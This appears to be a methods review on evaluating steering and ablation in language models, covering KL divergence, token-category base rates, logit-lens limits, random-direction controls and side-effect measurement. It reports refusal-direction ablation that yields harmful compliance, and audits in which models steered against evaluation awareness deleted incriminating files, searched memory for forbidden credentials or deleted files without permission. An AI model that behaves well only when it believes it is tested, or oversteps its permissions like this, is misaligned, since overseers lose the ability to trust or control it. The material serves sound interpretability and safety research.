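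The change in loss depends only on the correct token's probability, while KL divergence depends on changes in the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.5 in both runs, and the edit swaps the probabilities of two wrong tokens, 0.4 and 0.1. The loss doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

Changes in loss can also cancel out when some predictions improve and others get worse, so an average change near zero is poor evidence that an edit did little. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues tested an explanation of one GPT-2 attention head by removing everything the head did except the behaviour they had described. The explanation recovered 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when they counted the size of each change regardless of its direction.

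KL divergence is also useful for matching the size of different edits. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions at strengths that give the same average KL divergence on neutral sentences, but cautions that the edits may still disrupt a given task by different amounts. Edits with the same average can also affect different tokens.

### Categories, base rates and controls

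Researchers should fix the rules for classifying tokens before they look at the results, because it is easy to invent a label that fits the most affected tokens. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gives rules that a program can apply. After the program strips any surrounding spaces and line breaks, a token with nothing left is whitespace. A token made only of digits, periods, commas and plus signs, with at least one digit, is a number. One made only of punctuation is punctuation, and one on a list of 106 words is a function word. Everything else is classed as a content word, including word fragments and mixtures such as "x2", so that category is not limited to actual content words.

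A category's share of the total effect depends on both its average effect and its base rate, which is its share of all positions. If a category contains a fraction $s$ of the positions and its average effect is $r$ times the average over all positions, it accounts for a fraction $s\times r$ of the total. For example, a category with 2.6 times the average effect but only 5% of the positions accounts for 13% of the total.

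The ratio of 2.6 comes from an experiment by Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They studied five attention heads in the second and third layers of GPT-2 that write a token's position in the text into the residual stream. A 20-dimensional subspace captured 88% of the variance in the heads' combined output. They removed this subspace from the heads' outputs, but not from the rest of the stream, and measured the change in loss by the category of the token being predicted. The shares in the table are invented because the paper does not report how common each category was, but they reproduce the ratio for numbers.

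| Token being predicted | Measured change in loss (nats) | Invented share of positions | Resulting share of total effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inside a number | +0.028 | 5% | 13% |
| Start of a word | +0.016 | 65% | 95% |
| Punctuation | +0.002 | 12% | 2% |
| Continuation of a word | −0.006 | 18% | −10% |

With these shares, the ablation would damage number predictions most per token, but ordinary words would account for most of the total damage. Predictions of word continuations improved slightly, so the other shares add up to more than 100%.

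Over all tokens, the loss rose by 0.0117 nats. When Adler and colleagues removed the same subspace from second-layer heads that don't write into it, the loss rose by only 0.0003, and they report a specificity ratio of 38. This ratio compares two sets of heads, so it doesn't measure the difference between numbers and punctuation, whose effects differ by a factor of 14. A large ratio was also likely, because removing a subspace barely changes the output of heads that write little into it.

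Removing a random 20-dimensional subspace raised the loss by 0.0011, about a tenth as much as the real ablation. This control is rather lenient, since 20 random dimensions out of 768 contain on average only 2.6% of the squared length of a head's output. A stricter control would remove a component as large as the one removed in the real ablation.

The controls would also be more informative if Adler and colleagues had reported them by category. Numbers may be easy to disturb in general. If a random ablation also affected them 2.6 times as much as the average token, the pattern would be a property of numbers and not of the position subspace. Adler and colleagues conclude that the heads help the model continue sequences of words and numbers but don't help it assemble words from fragments. The lack of damage to word continuations supports the second claim. The first would be easier to judge if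 we knew whether the affected numbers were in lists, dates or other sequences where position matters.

### The token being predicted and the tokens that rise

Output changes can be grouped by the target, the token the model should predict, or by the tokens whose scores rise after an edit. If the correct next token is "9" and an edit moves probability from "9" to a space, the change counts as damage to a number when grouped by target and as a gain for whitespace when grouped by rising token. Both counts are correct, but a paper that reports only one can easily mislead readers.

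Li and colleagues mixed the activations in the last third of three models' layers with average activations, then tested how well the models predicted the token three places ahead in solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy on whitespace targets rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%, but a single space had become the top prediction at 70–91% of all positions, whatever the correct token was. The higher accuracy therefore does not show that the models had become better at predicting spaces.

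Which tokens rise in probability also depends on the strength of the edit. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, tokens unrelated to the steered concept reach their highest probability at lower strengths than most related tokens. A list of tokens that rise at a low strength can therefore include unrelated tokens that fall at a higher strength, so researchers should report the strength with the list.

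### The direct path and the path through later layers

A vector added to the residual stream changes the logits directly, through the output matrix, and indirectly, through the later layers. If $v$ is the added vector and $\delta$ is the total change in what later layers write, the change in the logits is roughly

$$\Delta\text{logits}\approx\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(WGv+WG\delta\right).$$

Here $W$ is the output matrix, $G$ contains the fixed weights that the final normalisation applies to each coordinate, and $\sigma$ is the scale it divides by. The formula ignores how the edit changes $\sigma$.

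When applied to a steering vector, the logit lens calculates only $Wv$ or $WGv$ and ranks the vocabulary by the result. At the last layer $\delta$ is zero, so this covers everything except normalisation, but at an earlier layer it may cover very little. The Jacobian lens from Mazaheri's experiments also includes the later layers' average response, though averaging can hide a response that occurs only in some contexts. Adler and colleagues found that the two lenses gave broadly the same tokens at layer 9 of GPT-2 and matching tokens at layer 11, the last layer.

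### What last-layer ablation does to the logits

When a researcher ablates a direction after the last layer, only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain, so it is possible to work out the effect exactly. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, did this for models that use RMSNorm. If the stream has $d$ dimensions, the logits for an activation $h$ are

$$\ell(h)=\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\,WGh.$$

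Let $u$ be the unit direction to ablate and $\kappa$ the cosine between $h$ and $u$. Ablation subtracts $\lVert h\rVert\kappa u$ from the activation and multiplies its length by $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. Putting both changes into the formula gives

$$\ell(h')=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}\left[\ell(h)-\sqrt d\,\kappa f\right],\qquad f=WGu.$$

The vector $f$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary and doesn't depend on the input. Dang and Ngo call $f$ the footprint and $\kappa$ the gate, because $\kappa$ sets how much of the footprint the edit subtracts for a given input. The factor in front of the brackets is positive and multiplies every logit equally, so it doesn't affect which token has the highest logit.

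Dang and Ngo measured an average gate of 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on benign prompts in Llama 3.2 3B. Suppose that $\sqrt d$ is 50 and the footprint's entry for "Sorry" is 0.1. Ignoring the common factor, the edit lowers the logit of "Sorry" by 1.6 at the average gate for harmful prompts and raises it by 1.4 at the average gate for benign prompts. Ablating the difference in means therefore changed the logits almost as much on benign prompts as on harmful ones, but in the opposite direction.

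The gate is far from zero on benign prompts because last-layer activations cluster around a shared direction, a long way from the origin. Let $m$ be this shared direction, $\omega$ the size of the cosine between $u$ and $m$, and $w$ the unit vector along the part of $u$ at right angles to $m$. The gate is then

$$\kappa=(u\cdot m)\cos(h,m)+\sqrt{1-\omega^2}\,\cos(h,w).$$

The first term is present on both ordinary text and harmful requests, and the second accounts for most of the difference between them. If the two terms have opposite signs on harmful requests, they partly cancel and the edit changes the output too little. In Llama 3.2 3B, $\omega$ was 0.44 and the average cosine with $w$ on harmful prompts was 0.58, so the second term was about $0.90\times0.58=0.52$. Since the whole gate was only 0.32, the first term must have cancelled about 0.20 of the second. After the ablation, the model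 still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal.

Dang and Ngo instead attribute under-firing to the part of $u$ along $m$, which takes up some of $u$'s fixed length. This explains the factor of 0.90, but most of the weakness in this model comes from the cancellation.

An edit that is too strong can also make the text collapse into repetition. When $\sqrt d\,\kappa f$ varies more across the vocabulary than the original logits do, the footprint largely determines the next token, so the model picks the same few tokens at every step. In Gemma 2 9B, the spread of the subtracted vector was 1.03 times that of the original logits, and half of the outputs degenerated, for example into a string of "Here". For every other combination of model and direction, the ratio was at most 0.90 and collapse was rare. Only one model had a ratio above 1, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

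The proposed repair is to ablate $w$ instead of $u$. In Llama 3.2 3B, this raised the share of harmful requests that produced a fluent harmful answer from 10.3% to 56.7% and lowered the share of benign answers that changed substantially from 44% to 26%. In Gemma 2 9B, collapse fell from 50% to 1%, but the share of successful harmful answers stayed near 14%. The model no longer opened with a refusal, but 116 of 240 answers later deflected the request.

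Across eight models, the formula predicted the first token of the edited output for 96.1% of prompts. Dang and Ngo therefore explain the edit itself very well, but their formula takes $h$ as given, so it doesn't explain how the earlier layers produced the refusal, and it would not hold for an edit at an earlier layer.

### A vector that mostly writes "To"

The opening word of an answer can account for a large change in a model's ability. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improved a model's answers to mathematics problems without changing its weights. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the performance gap between the original model and one steered at every layer.

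The logit lens ranked "To" first for this vector. Its cosine with the output-matrix row for "To" was 0.37, compared with 0.16 for the next-ranked token. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at every position, but it raised the probability of "To" mainly at the start of the answer. This is the expected effect of adding a constant to a logit. If "To" starts with a probability of 10%, adding 3 to its logit raises that to 69%. If it starts at one in a million, the same addition raises it only to about 20 in a million.

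They then removed the vector and made the answer begin with "To". When the model always chose its most likely token, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 35.5%, while the vector had raised it to 38.7%. When the model sampled its tokens at random, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 25.5%, while the vector had raised it to 29.4%. One word therefore reproduced about three quarters of the vector's improvement. This is much stronger evidence than the list of tokens alone, because it tests whether the boosted token is enough to produce the benefit.

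The same kind of vector also favoured opening words in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was much less useful. It mainly promoted "Step" at the start of the answer, although the logit lens had ranked "final" slightly higher. Accuracy rose by three percentage points under random sampling and hardly at all when the model always chose the most likely token.

Sinii and colleagues found that a vector added at the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model improved accuracy partly through its effect on the final block. They tested this by adding the vector at later points instead. When they added it after the final block, where it could affect the output only directly, accuracy still improved, but by less. When they added it between that block's attention and MLP, more than half of the original gain remained, so the MLP also contributed.

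Surprisingly, adding the vector only to the values of one attention head restored the full effect. This doesn't mean that the head had found some relevant token. Attention weights $a_i$ add up to 1, so adding a constant vector $c$ to every value gives

$$\sum_i a_i(v_i+c)=\sum_i a_iv_i+c.$$

The head passes on $c$ no matter what it attends to, and its output weights convert the vector into one the MLP can use. A vector trained directly for the position after attention worked equally well. In examples, the second-last-layer vector favoured "calculations" over "solution" and promoted line breaks and the start of code comments. The experiment establishes only which parts of the last block carried the effect, although these tokens look like signs of more careful reasoning.

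### Backtracking without a direct boost to "Wait"

Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning that they abandon one approach to a problem and try another, and they tend to mark the switch with words such as "Wait". A backtracking vector might therefore only raise the score of "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) tested this explanation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by further training Llama 3.1 8B.

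Researchers ran the original Llama model on the reasoning model's text and computed a difference in means at layer 10, using tokens roughly 8 to 13 places before each instance of backtracking. Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more. But the logit lens showed no significant boost to tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers boosted those tokens but were less effective for steering.

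The comparison between the two models is even more convincing. The same vector did not cause backtracking in the original Llama model, so the response must depend on something the further training changed. The logit lens showed no boost with either model's output matrix, so this change is probably in the later layers.

The result rules out a direct boost to the listed words, but later layers could still convert the vector into a simple preference for "Wait", which the logit lens at layer 10 would miss. Ward and colleagues mainly measured backtracking by a token category, the share of output words that were "wait" or "hmm", and checked that this agreed acceptably with the judgements of people and another language model. Adding random noise also raised the share of "Wait" noticeably, though much less than the vector did. They also found that backtracking and the direction each sometimes occurred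 without the other, and they suspect that the direction is one of several signals.

Logit-lens results sometimes predict steering well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the lens to decode activations from 24 families of simple questions and measured how often it gave the correct answer. The lens's best accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Gemma 2 2B, steering factual answers worked only in late layers, where the lens could already decode them.

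Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. Billa measured the probability of one specified next token, which favors a method that reads the model's preference for that token. Backtracking takes many tokens, and a vector can start it by changing something much earlier in the process. Layer depth also accounts for part of Billa's result. In tests that compared layers for the same kind of question, the pooled correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after controlling for layer.

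### When the mix of tokens looks like a difference between layers

Comparing edits on two collections of text can suggest a specialisation that doesn't exist. Suppose that editing layer A lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on numbers and 1 point on words, whatever the text, while editing layer B lowers it by 2 points on both. A mathematics text has 20% numbers and an encyclopedia has 2%. The average damage is then:

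| Edit | Mathematics text | Encyclopedia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layer A | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Layer B | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

Layer A affects each category of token the same way in both texts, but it seems to matter more for mathematics because the mathematics text contains more numbers. Similarly, a direction can seem to matter more for one set of prompts than another because the two sets contain different proportions of each category.

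Li and colleagues looked for this effect in comparisons of early and late layers on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and Wikitext, a collection of encyclopedia articles. They took the extra damage that an early edit did to GSM8K and subtracted the extra damage that a late edit did. A positive result would suggest that early layers are specialised for mathematics. In Qwen2.5-7B, the result was +0.025 over all tokens but −0.025 without whitespace. Whitespace alone gave +0.518, and every other category gave a negative figure. Leaving out whitespace also reversed the sign in the Llama and Gemma models.

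The difference in token mix explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. When Li and colleagues weighted both texts by GSM8K's token mix, in which 8.1% of targets were whitespace, the result for Qwen was still +0.021. With Wikitext's mix, in which 2.5% were whitespace, it was −0.012. The effect on whitespace was so large that the weight given to that category determined the sign of the average. Late edits caused this effect by making the models predict spaces almost everywhere in GSM8K, so it is poor evidence that early layers do mathematics.

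Accuracy can also fall further in categories that the model already predicts well. Li and colleagues found that the size of a small remaining effect on content words tracked the share of those words that the unedited model predicted correctly. Researchers who use accuracy should therefore report each category's baseline accuracy, or use a continuous measure such as loss.

### The same token in different contexts

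A token's identity may be a poor guide to where a model changes. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The team measured how much the predictions differed at each position using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. Predictions barely changed at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another.

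The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions with large changes, but most occurrences of "the" were at positions with little change. Common words will often top such a list just because they are common. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, 500 of which are "the", and 300 positions change a lot. If 12 of those 300 are "the", it may well be the most frequent token among them, even though only 2.4% of its occurrences change a lot, compared with 3% of all tokens.

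Context also determines which changes matter. When the team generated text with the original model but let the trained model choose a small fraction of the tokens, accuracy rose progressively towards the trained model's. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's choices into the trained model's text removed the gain. These experiments compared two sets of weights rather than testing an activation edit, but studies of directions have the same problem, because an average change for "function words" can combine many occurrences that don't matter with a few that change the rest of the answer.

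An effect attributed to a category of opening words may also be due to their position. Changes were larger on average near the beginning of answers, and "To" mattered in Sinii and colleagues' experiment mostly as the first word. Researchers can check for this by comparing tokens of the same category at different positions, or tokens of different categories at the same position.

### From a category to a mechanism

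Knowing which categories of tokens an intervention affects is most useful when a proposed mechanism predicts them beforehand. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a model predicts where lines of text break, which requires a running count of the characters in the line. If a subspace holds that count, removing it should mainly harm predictions of line breaks. Ablating the subspace at one early layer had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break. Replacing a six-dimensional part of the activation with its average value for a different character count also changed where the model broke lines. These results link the subspace to line-break prediction, but they don't identify every step between the count and the line break.

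Ablating two categories separately and measuring the effect on both can rule out that one is just easier to damage. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) found separate subspaces for nouns and verbs in BERT. Ablating the noun subspace made the model worse at choosing a subject that agreed with its verb, with little effect on its choice of verb. Ablating the verb subspace produced the opposite pattern. Neither ablation had much effect on whether BERT predicted nouns where nouns belonged and verbs where verbs belonged. The subspaces therefore mattered for agreement, a narrower role than their names suggest.

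Without such tests, a shift towards a category of words is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes a method that adds scores to tokens typical of a chosen class of text without editing any internal activations. The share of those tokens in the output rose, while tokens typical of other classes stayed at or below their usual share. The researchers shuffled the scores among the tokens as a control. An internal steering vector could produce the same pattern, so the pattern can't establish that the vector changed the model's representation of the class.

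The words can also change more than the behaviour does. When Dang and Ngo applied their last-layer ablation to emotions at three times the normal strength, it removed 60% of the emotion's words, but the emotion a judge found in the text fell by only 19 points. The direction for anger mostly affected closing quotation marks, because the angry texts contained so much shouted dialogue. Ablating it moved the anger from the dialogue to the narration.

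## Side effects and random-direction controls

It is hard to show that an edit to a large chat model is specific, because nobody can test everything the model does. Researchers instead use controls, each of which can rule out a different explanation for a result.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any disturbance of this size would do the same | Other meaningful directions may do the same |
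| Unrelated behaviours | The edit changes many things at once | Behaviours that nobody measured may change |
| Several strengths | The effect occurs only at one lucky setting | A steady effect on the target may come with steady side effects |
| Reversed sign | The effect is damage, which either sign would cause | The two signs may work by different routes |
| Directions refitted on separate data | The direction reflects quirks of a few examples | Both samples may share the same flaw |

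A random vector of matched length is a fair control for steering but a weak one for ablation, because ablating a random direction usually removes very little of the activation. Jiang therefore matched random directions by variance in the small models.

The number of random vectors tested also matters. If a fraction $q$ of all random vectors would have an effect, the chance that none of $k$ tested vectors has one is $(1-q)^k$. For $k=10$ and $q=0.26$, this is about 5%, so finding no effect with ten random vectors is still compatible with about a quarter of all random vectors having one.

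### Clarifying questions in Llama 3.3 70B

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used most of these controls in Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts asked for something slightly inappropriate, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The model asked for clarification instead of answering on 42 of 100 prompts. A panel of language models labelled each response blind to which model had written it.

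Jalal-Kamali computed a difference in means from last-prompt-token activations at layer 40 of 80 on half of the prompts, and tested it on the other half. Adding the unit vector at strengths of −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12 produced clarifying questions on 0, 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86% of the test prompts, respectively. At the largest strengths, the added vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer, but the text remained fluent and on task.

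The ablation experiment removed the direction at every layer. Jalal-Kamali then exchanged the two halves, fitted a new direction and repeated the test.

| Clarifying questions on 50 test prompts | No edit | Direction ablated | Random direction ablated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First split | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second split | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of prompts. Adding the direction is enough to change how often the model asks for clarification, and the model normally relies on it enough that ablating it reliably does damage.

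The random control is a weaker test than it appears in the table. At layer 40, a random direction would typically remove about 0.13 units from an activation 12 units long. Jalal-Kamali points out that the random ablation still had some effect, changing the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. But changed wording is easy to produce, because a tiny numerical change can alter one word and therefore everything after it. The steering experiment used no random vectors. Its reversed-sign test partly makes up for this, since a general disturbance would be unlikely to eliminate the questions with one sign and more than double them with the other.

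After the ablation, 12 of the 44 prompts that originally led to a clarifying question still did, so the model can ask for clarification without any component along the ablated direction. (In the first split, two other prompts led to a question only after the ablation.) Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction carries most of the behaviour but not all of it. However, the share of responses that change does not measure the direction's share of the mechanism. If the model asks a question whenever some signal passes a threshold, the share of responses that change also depends on how far above the threshold the signal was for each prompt before the ablation.

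Sampling error may explain some of the surviving cases. Suppose each half's direction is a common direction plus independent error of the same size. A cosine of 0.82 between the halves implies that each has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.82}\approx0.91$ with the common direction. Ablating either half's direction would leave 18% of a feature's own component along the common direction, perhaps enough to produce the response on some prompts. Fitting the direction on all 100 prompts would reduce this to about 10%, and testing it on new prompts could show whether fewer cases survive. If the number did not fall, a separate route to the same response would become more likely.

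The results also don't establish that the edit affects only this kind of response. A probe trained on activations from a 1B-parameter model that had produced none of the responses predicted them with 72% accuracy, compared with 87% for the 70B model and 50% for guessing. The prompts that led to questions were evidently more ambiguous. The direction may therefore partly represent ambiguity, and ablating it might stop the model from asking questions it needs to ask. Jalal-Kamali didn't test for this or for changes in unrelated behaviour.

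### Entanglement between behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, first released as SteeringControl, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested unrelated behaviours on a much larger scale. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards complying with harmful requests, hallucinating less or showing less bias. They measured changes on 17 datasets that also covered reasoning, truthfulness, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as sycophancy.

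They call unintended changes entanglement and measure them as

$$E=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\left(y'_d-y_d\right)^2},$$

where $P$ is the set of datasets outside the target group, and $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering. Squaring the changes means that improvements count as much as declines, and that one large change outweighs several small ones. If one of 16 datasets moves by 40 percentage points and the others stay the same, $E$ is 10 points, just as it would be if all 16 moved by 10.

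Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most. Average entanglement for the most affected group exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2% in every case. The largest single decline was 76%, in a social behaviour. Many steering studies check only knowledge and reasoning, so they would miss the largest side effects.

These side effects are hard to predict. Steering against hallucination made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Making the models comply with harmful requests severely damaged Llama's scores on explicit bias and everyday morality but hardly affected Qwen's. Some side effects were improvements. After directional ablation removed refusals, Llama and Qwen were less likely to shift the meaning of an opinion when asked to rephrase it.

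Siu and colleagues normally rejected candidate directions that changed predictions too much on ordinary instructions, measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried applying the edit only when a detector classified the prompt as relevant. For harmful requests, this was as effective as steering without the filter and caused fewer side effects. But in Llama, conditional steering against one type of hallucination still made the model more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

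The entanglement score compares a steered model with an unsteered one, so it includes any effect a random vector of the same size would have had, which can be considerable. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random vectors raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 2–27%, depending on the model. The later conference version gives a range of 1–13%.

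If steering a model towards honesty raises its harmful compliance from 0% to 5%, the rise is weak evidence that honesty and harmlessness share a direction, because a random vector might have a similar effect. A safeguard can fail in many ways, and a random disturbance may only need to cause one of them. Random vectors had almost no effect in the sentiment experiments, where the edit had to produce a particular change. Random controls are thus especially important when the measured outcome is a failure, including the loss of a behaviour after ablation.

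### Variation between models and behaviours

A direction that works in one model may have no useful counterpart in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods edit activations. One adds a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, to the residual stream. The other takes an activation, called a task vector, from a prompt with worked examples and substitutes it for the activation in a prompt without them. Either method should make the model perform a simple task, such as giving a word's antonym, without seeing an example.

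Da Silva and colleagues compared each result with the model's accuracy after five examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations that passed each threshold.

| Method | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

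Even these figures are optimistic, because they use each combination's best score over all the settings tried. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and differences in architecture did not explain which models responded. The third method, DoLa, compares the predictions of different layers without editing activations. It substantially improved truthfulness scores in the first Llama model, on which it was originally tested, but in few of the other models.

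None of the three methods uses a difference in means, so these percentages don't apply to refusal or sentiment directions. They are still a good reason not to generalise from a few models. The evidence for the refusal direction is broader, because Arditi and colleagues tested it in 13 models.

Steering is also unreliable within a single model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. A vector that works on average may do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and also when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector.

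Both measures concern the activations where the researcher computes the vector, but the effect of steering also depends on how later layers respond. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. This fits the earlier finding that some directions separate two classes almost perfectly but hardly affect the output.

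### Steering in audits of frontier models

Developers have begun to use steering to test whether their most capable models behave well only because they recognise a test. They usually suppress a model's internal signs of this recognition, which is called evaluation awareness, and measure whether the model misbehaves more often.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in 2025, describes such an experiment with 100 honeypots, scenarios that give the model an apparent chance to misbehave without being caught. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them and remarked in more than 80% that it was being tested. Anthropic then steered against 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were SAE latents with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and another describing it as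 real.

Steering against any of the 14 vectors reduced remarks about testing. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors and was 0–5% with most of the others. Steering with ten random SAE latents of the same length reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions. Random latents are a better control here than arbitrary vectors because an SAE learns directions along which the model's activations vary. The result is decent evidence that the misaligned actions did not come merely from disturbing the activations.

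The control has gaps. Anthropic scaled the random latents to match the ten chosen latents but not the four contrast vectors, whose lengths varied. It also chose the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effects without garbling the text. No vector produced misbehaviour on a set of financial crime scenarios, and the rate rose only to a few percent on research sabotage.

Anthropic also considers two other explanations. The vectors may contain some representation of good behaviour along with evaluation awareness, or the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any visible deliberation, which would fit impaired reasoning. In unsteered runs of an earlier version, the activity of four latents only weakly predicted whether the model would misbehave. Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's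 good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a much stronger claim.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview instead used control vectors from pairs of similar sentences with no relevance to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The tested vectors came from contrasts about being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The control vectors are more demanding controls than arbitrary vectors because they also come from contrasts. Steering an early version of the model against any of the three tested vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The control vectors had modest or statistically insignificant effects.

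Other experiments in the same system card show why results from reversed signs and different strengths need careful interpretation. In one transcript, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to use. Steering with either sign along a latent for "unsafe and risky code" suppressed the search. The model pursued the task by ordinary means when the sign was negative, and often called the task unsafe and refused when it was positive. If only credential searches were counted, both results might be mistaken for general damage, even though the responses were coherent. In some other scenarios, moderate steering along such latents increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it.

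A vector's side effects can also be hard to predict from its label. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, activity along the positive-emotion vectors was higher than usual just before destructive actions. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the vectors matter in ordinary use than the steering results alone.

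Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again included steering against evaluation awareness. It added steering against grader awareness, the model's representation of being scored, and this steering changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding environments.

In all these audits, nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it had believed the scenario was real. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* avoids this problem by training a model to use Python type hints, which are optional labels for data types, during evaluation but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector during evaluation made the model act as if it were deployed. Because the researchers had trained this difference into the model, they knew which behaviour the vector should reveal. This validates the method for that model, but evaluation awareness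 that develops during ordinary training may have a more complicated representation.

### Whether a better direction would remove the side effects

One reply to the unfavourable evidence is that side effects come from poor estimates of the direction. On this view, a difference in means contains the target plus whatever else distinguished the two sets of prompts, and a cleaner vector would be selective. Two results give this some support. The refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues trained lowered TruthfulQA scores less than the difference in means did, and the KL filter in *SteeringSafety* reduced side effects just by selecting better directions from the existing candidates.

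But most of the TruthfulQA drop remained after training. Trained directions improve mainly on what the training penalises, and may still have side effects that it did not penalise. Wang and Veitch's edits also showed that controlling a model better does not provide better evidence about its mechanism.

More elaborate estimation can also make a direction less stable. Jalal-Kamali compared the difference in means with ridge regression, which fits a linear predictor while penalising large weights. Both separated the test prompts well, with AUROC scores of 0.89 and 0.96 for the difference in means and 0.96 and 0.91 for ridge regression. But the ridge directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the difference in means. With 8,192 dimensions and 50 training prompts, many directions can predict the responses about equally well. Jalal-Kamali did not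 steer or ablate with the ridge directions, so the comparison does not measure their side effects.

The way researchers use a direction may matter as much as the way they estimate it. Three of the five methods in *SteeringSafety* compute a difference in means. For harmful compliance, Siu and colleagues divided each method's effect on the target by its entanglement:

| Method based on a difference in means | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
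|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Affine concept editing, one layer | 5.96 | 7.72 | 9.40 |
| Directional ablation, all layers | not reported | 6.50 | 4.48 |
| Contrastive activation addition, one layer | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

The third method takes its activations from multiple-choice prompts and adds the vector only after the instruction, so prompt format, operation and position all differ. The table can't separate their effects, but the estimation method alone evidently doesn't determine how selective an edit is. The ratio is also unreliable when both numbers are small. One method scored 8.70 for reducing bias in Qwen even though it had little effect on bias. Because entanglement can't be negative, a negative ratio means that the target behaviour got worse, although Siu and colleagues describe it as more entanglement than improvement.

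Even a perfectly estimated average can be a poor description of individual cases. Suppose that the activation differences between paired examples all have a length of 1, and that any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The averages of two separate sets of 50 pairs would then have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9/50}\approx0.85.$$

A typical pair's difference would still have a cosine of only about 0.3 with either average. More data would bring the two averages closer but would barely change the 0.3. Agreement between halves, like the 0.82 in Llama, therefore shows that the estimate of the average is good, but not that a single direction fits every prompt.

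Braun's results suggest that this second problem is common. Seven types of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but performed similarly overall. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. If bad prompts were the main cause of unreliability, some of the seven should have done much better. Braun concludes that one linear direction is often too simple to approximate how the model represents the behaviour.

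To test whether side effects come from errors in estimating a direction, researchers could fit a direction to each half of the data and measure how each one affects unrelated behaviours. Side effects caused by sampling error should differ between the halves and shrink as the dataset grows. Any that stay the same must come from something the halves share, such as a flaw in the prompts, an overlap between concepts or the way later layers respond to the edit.
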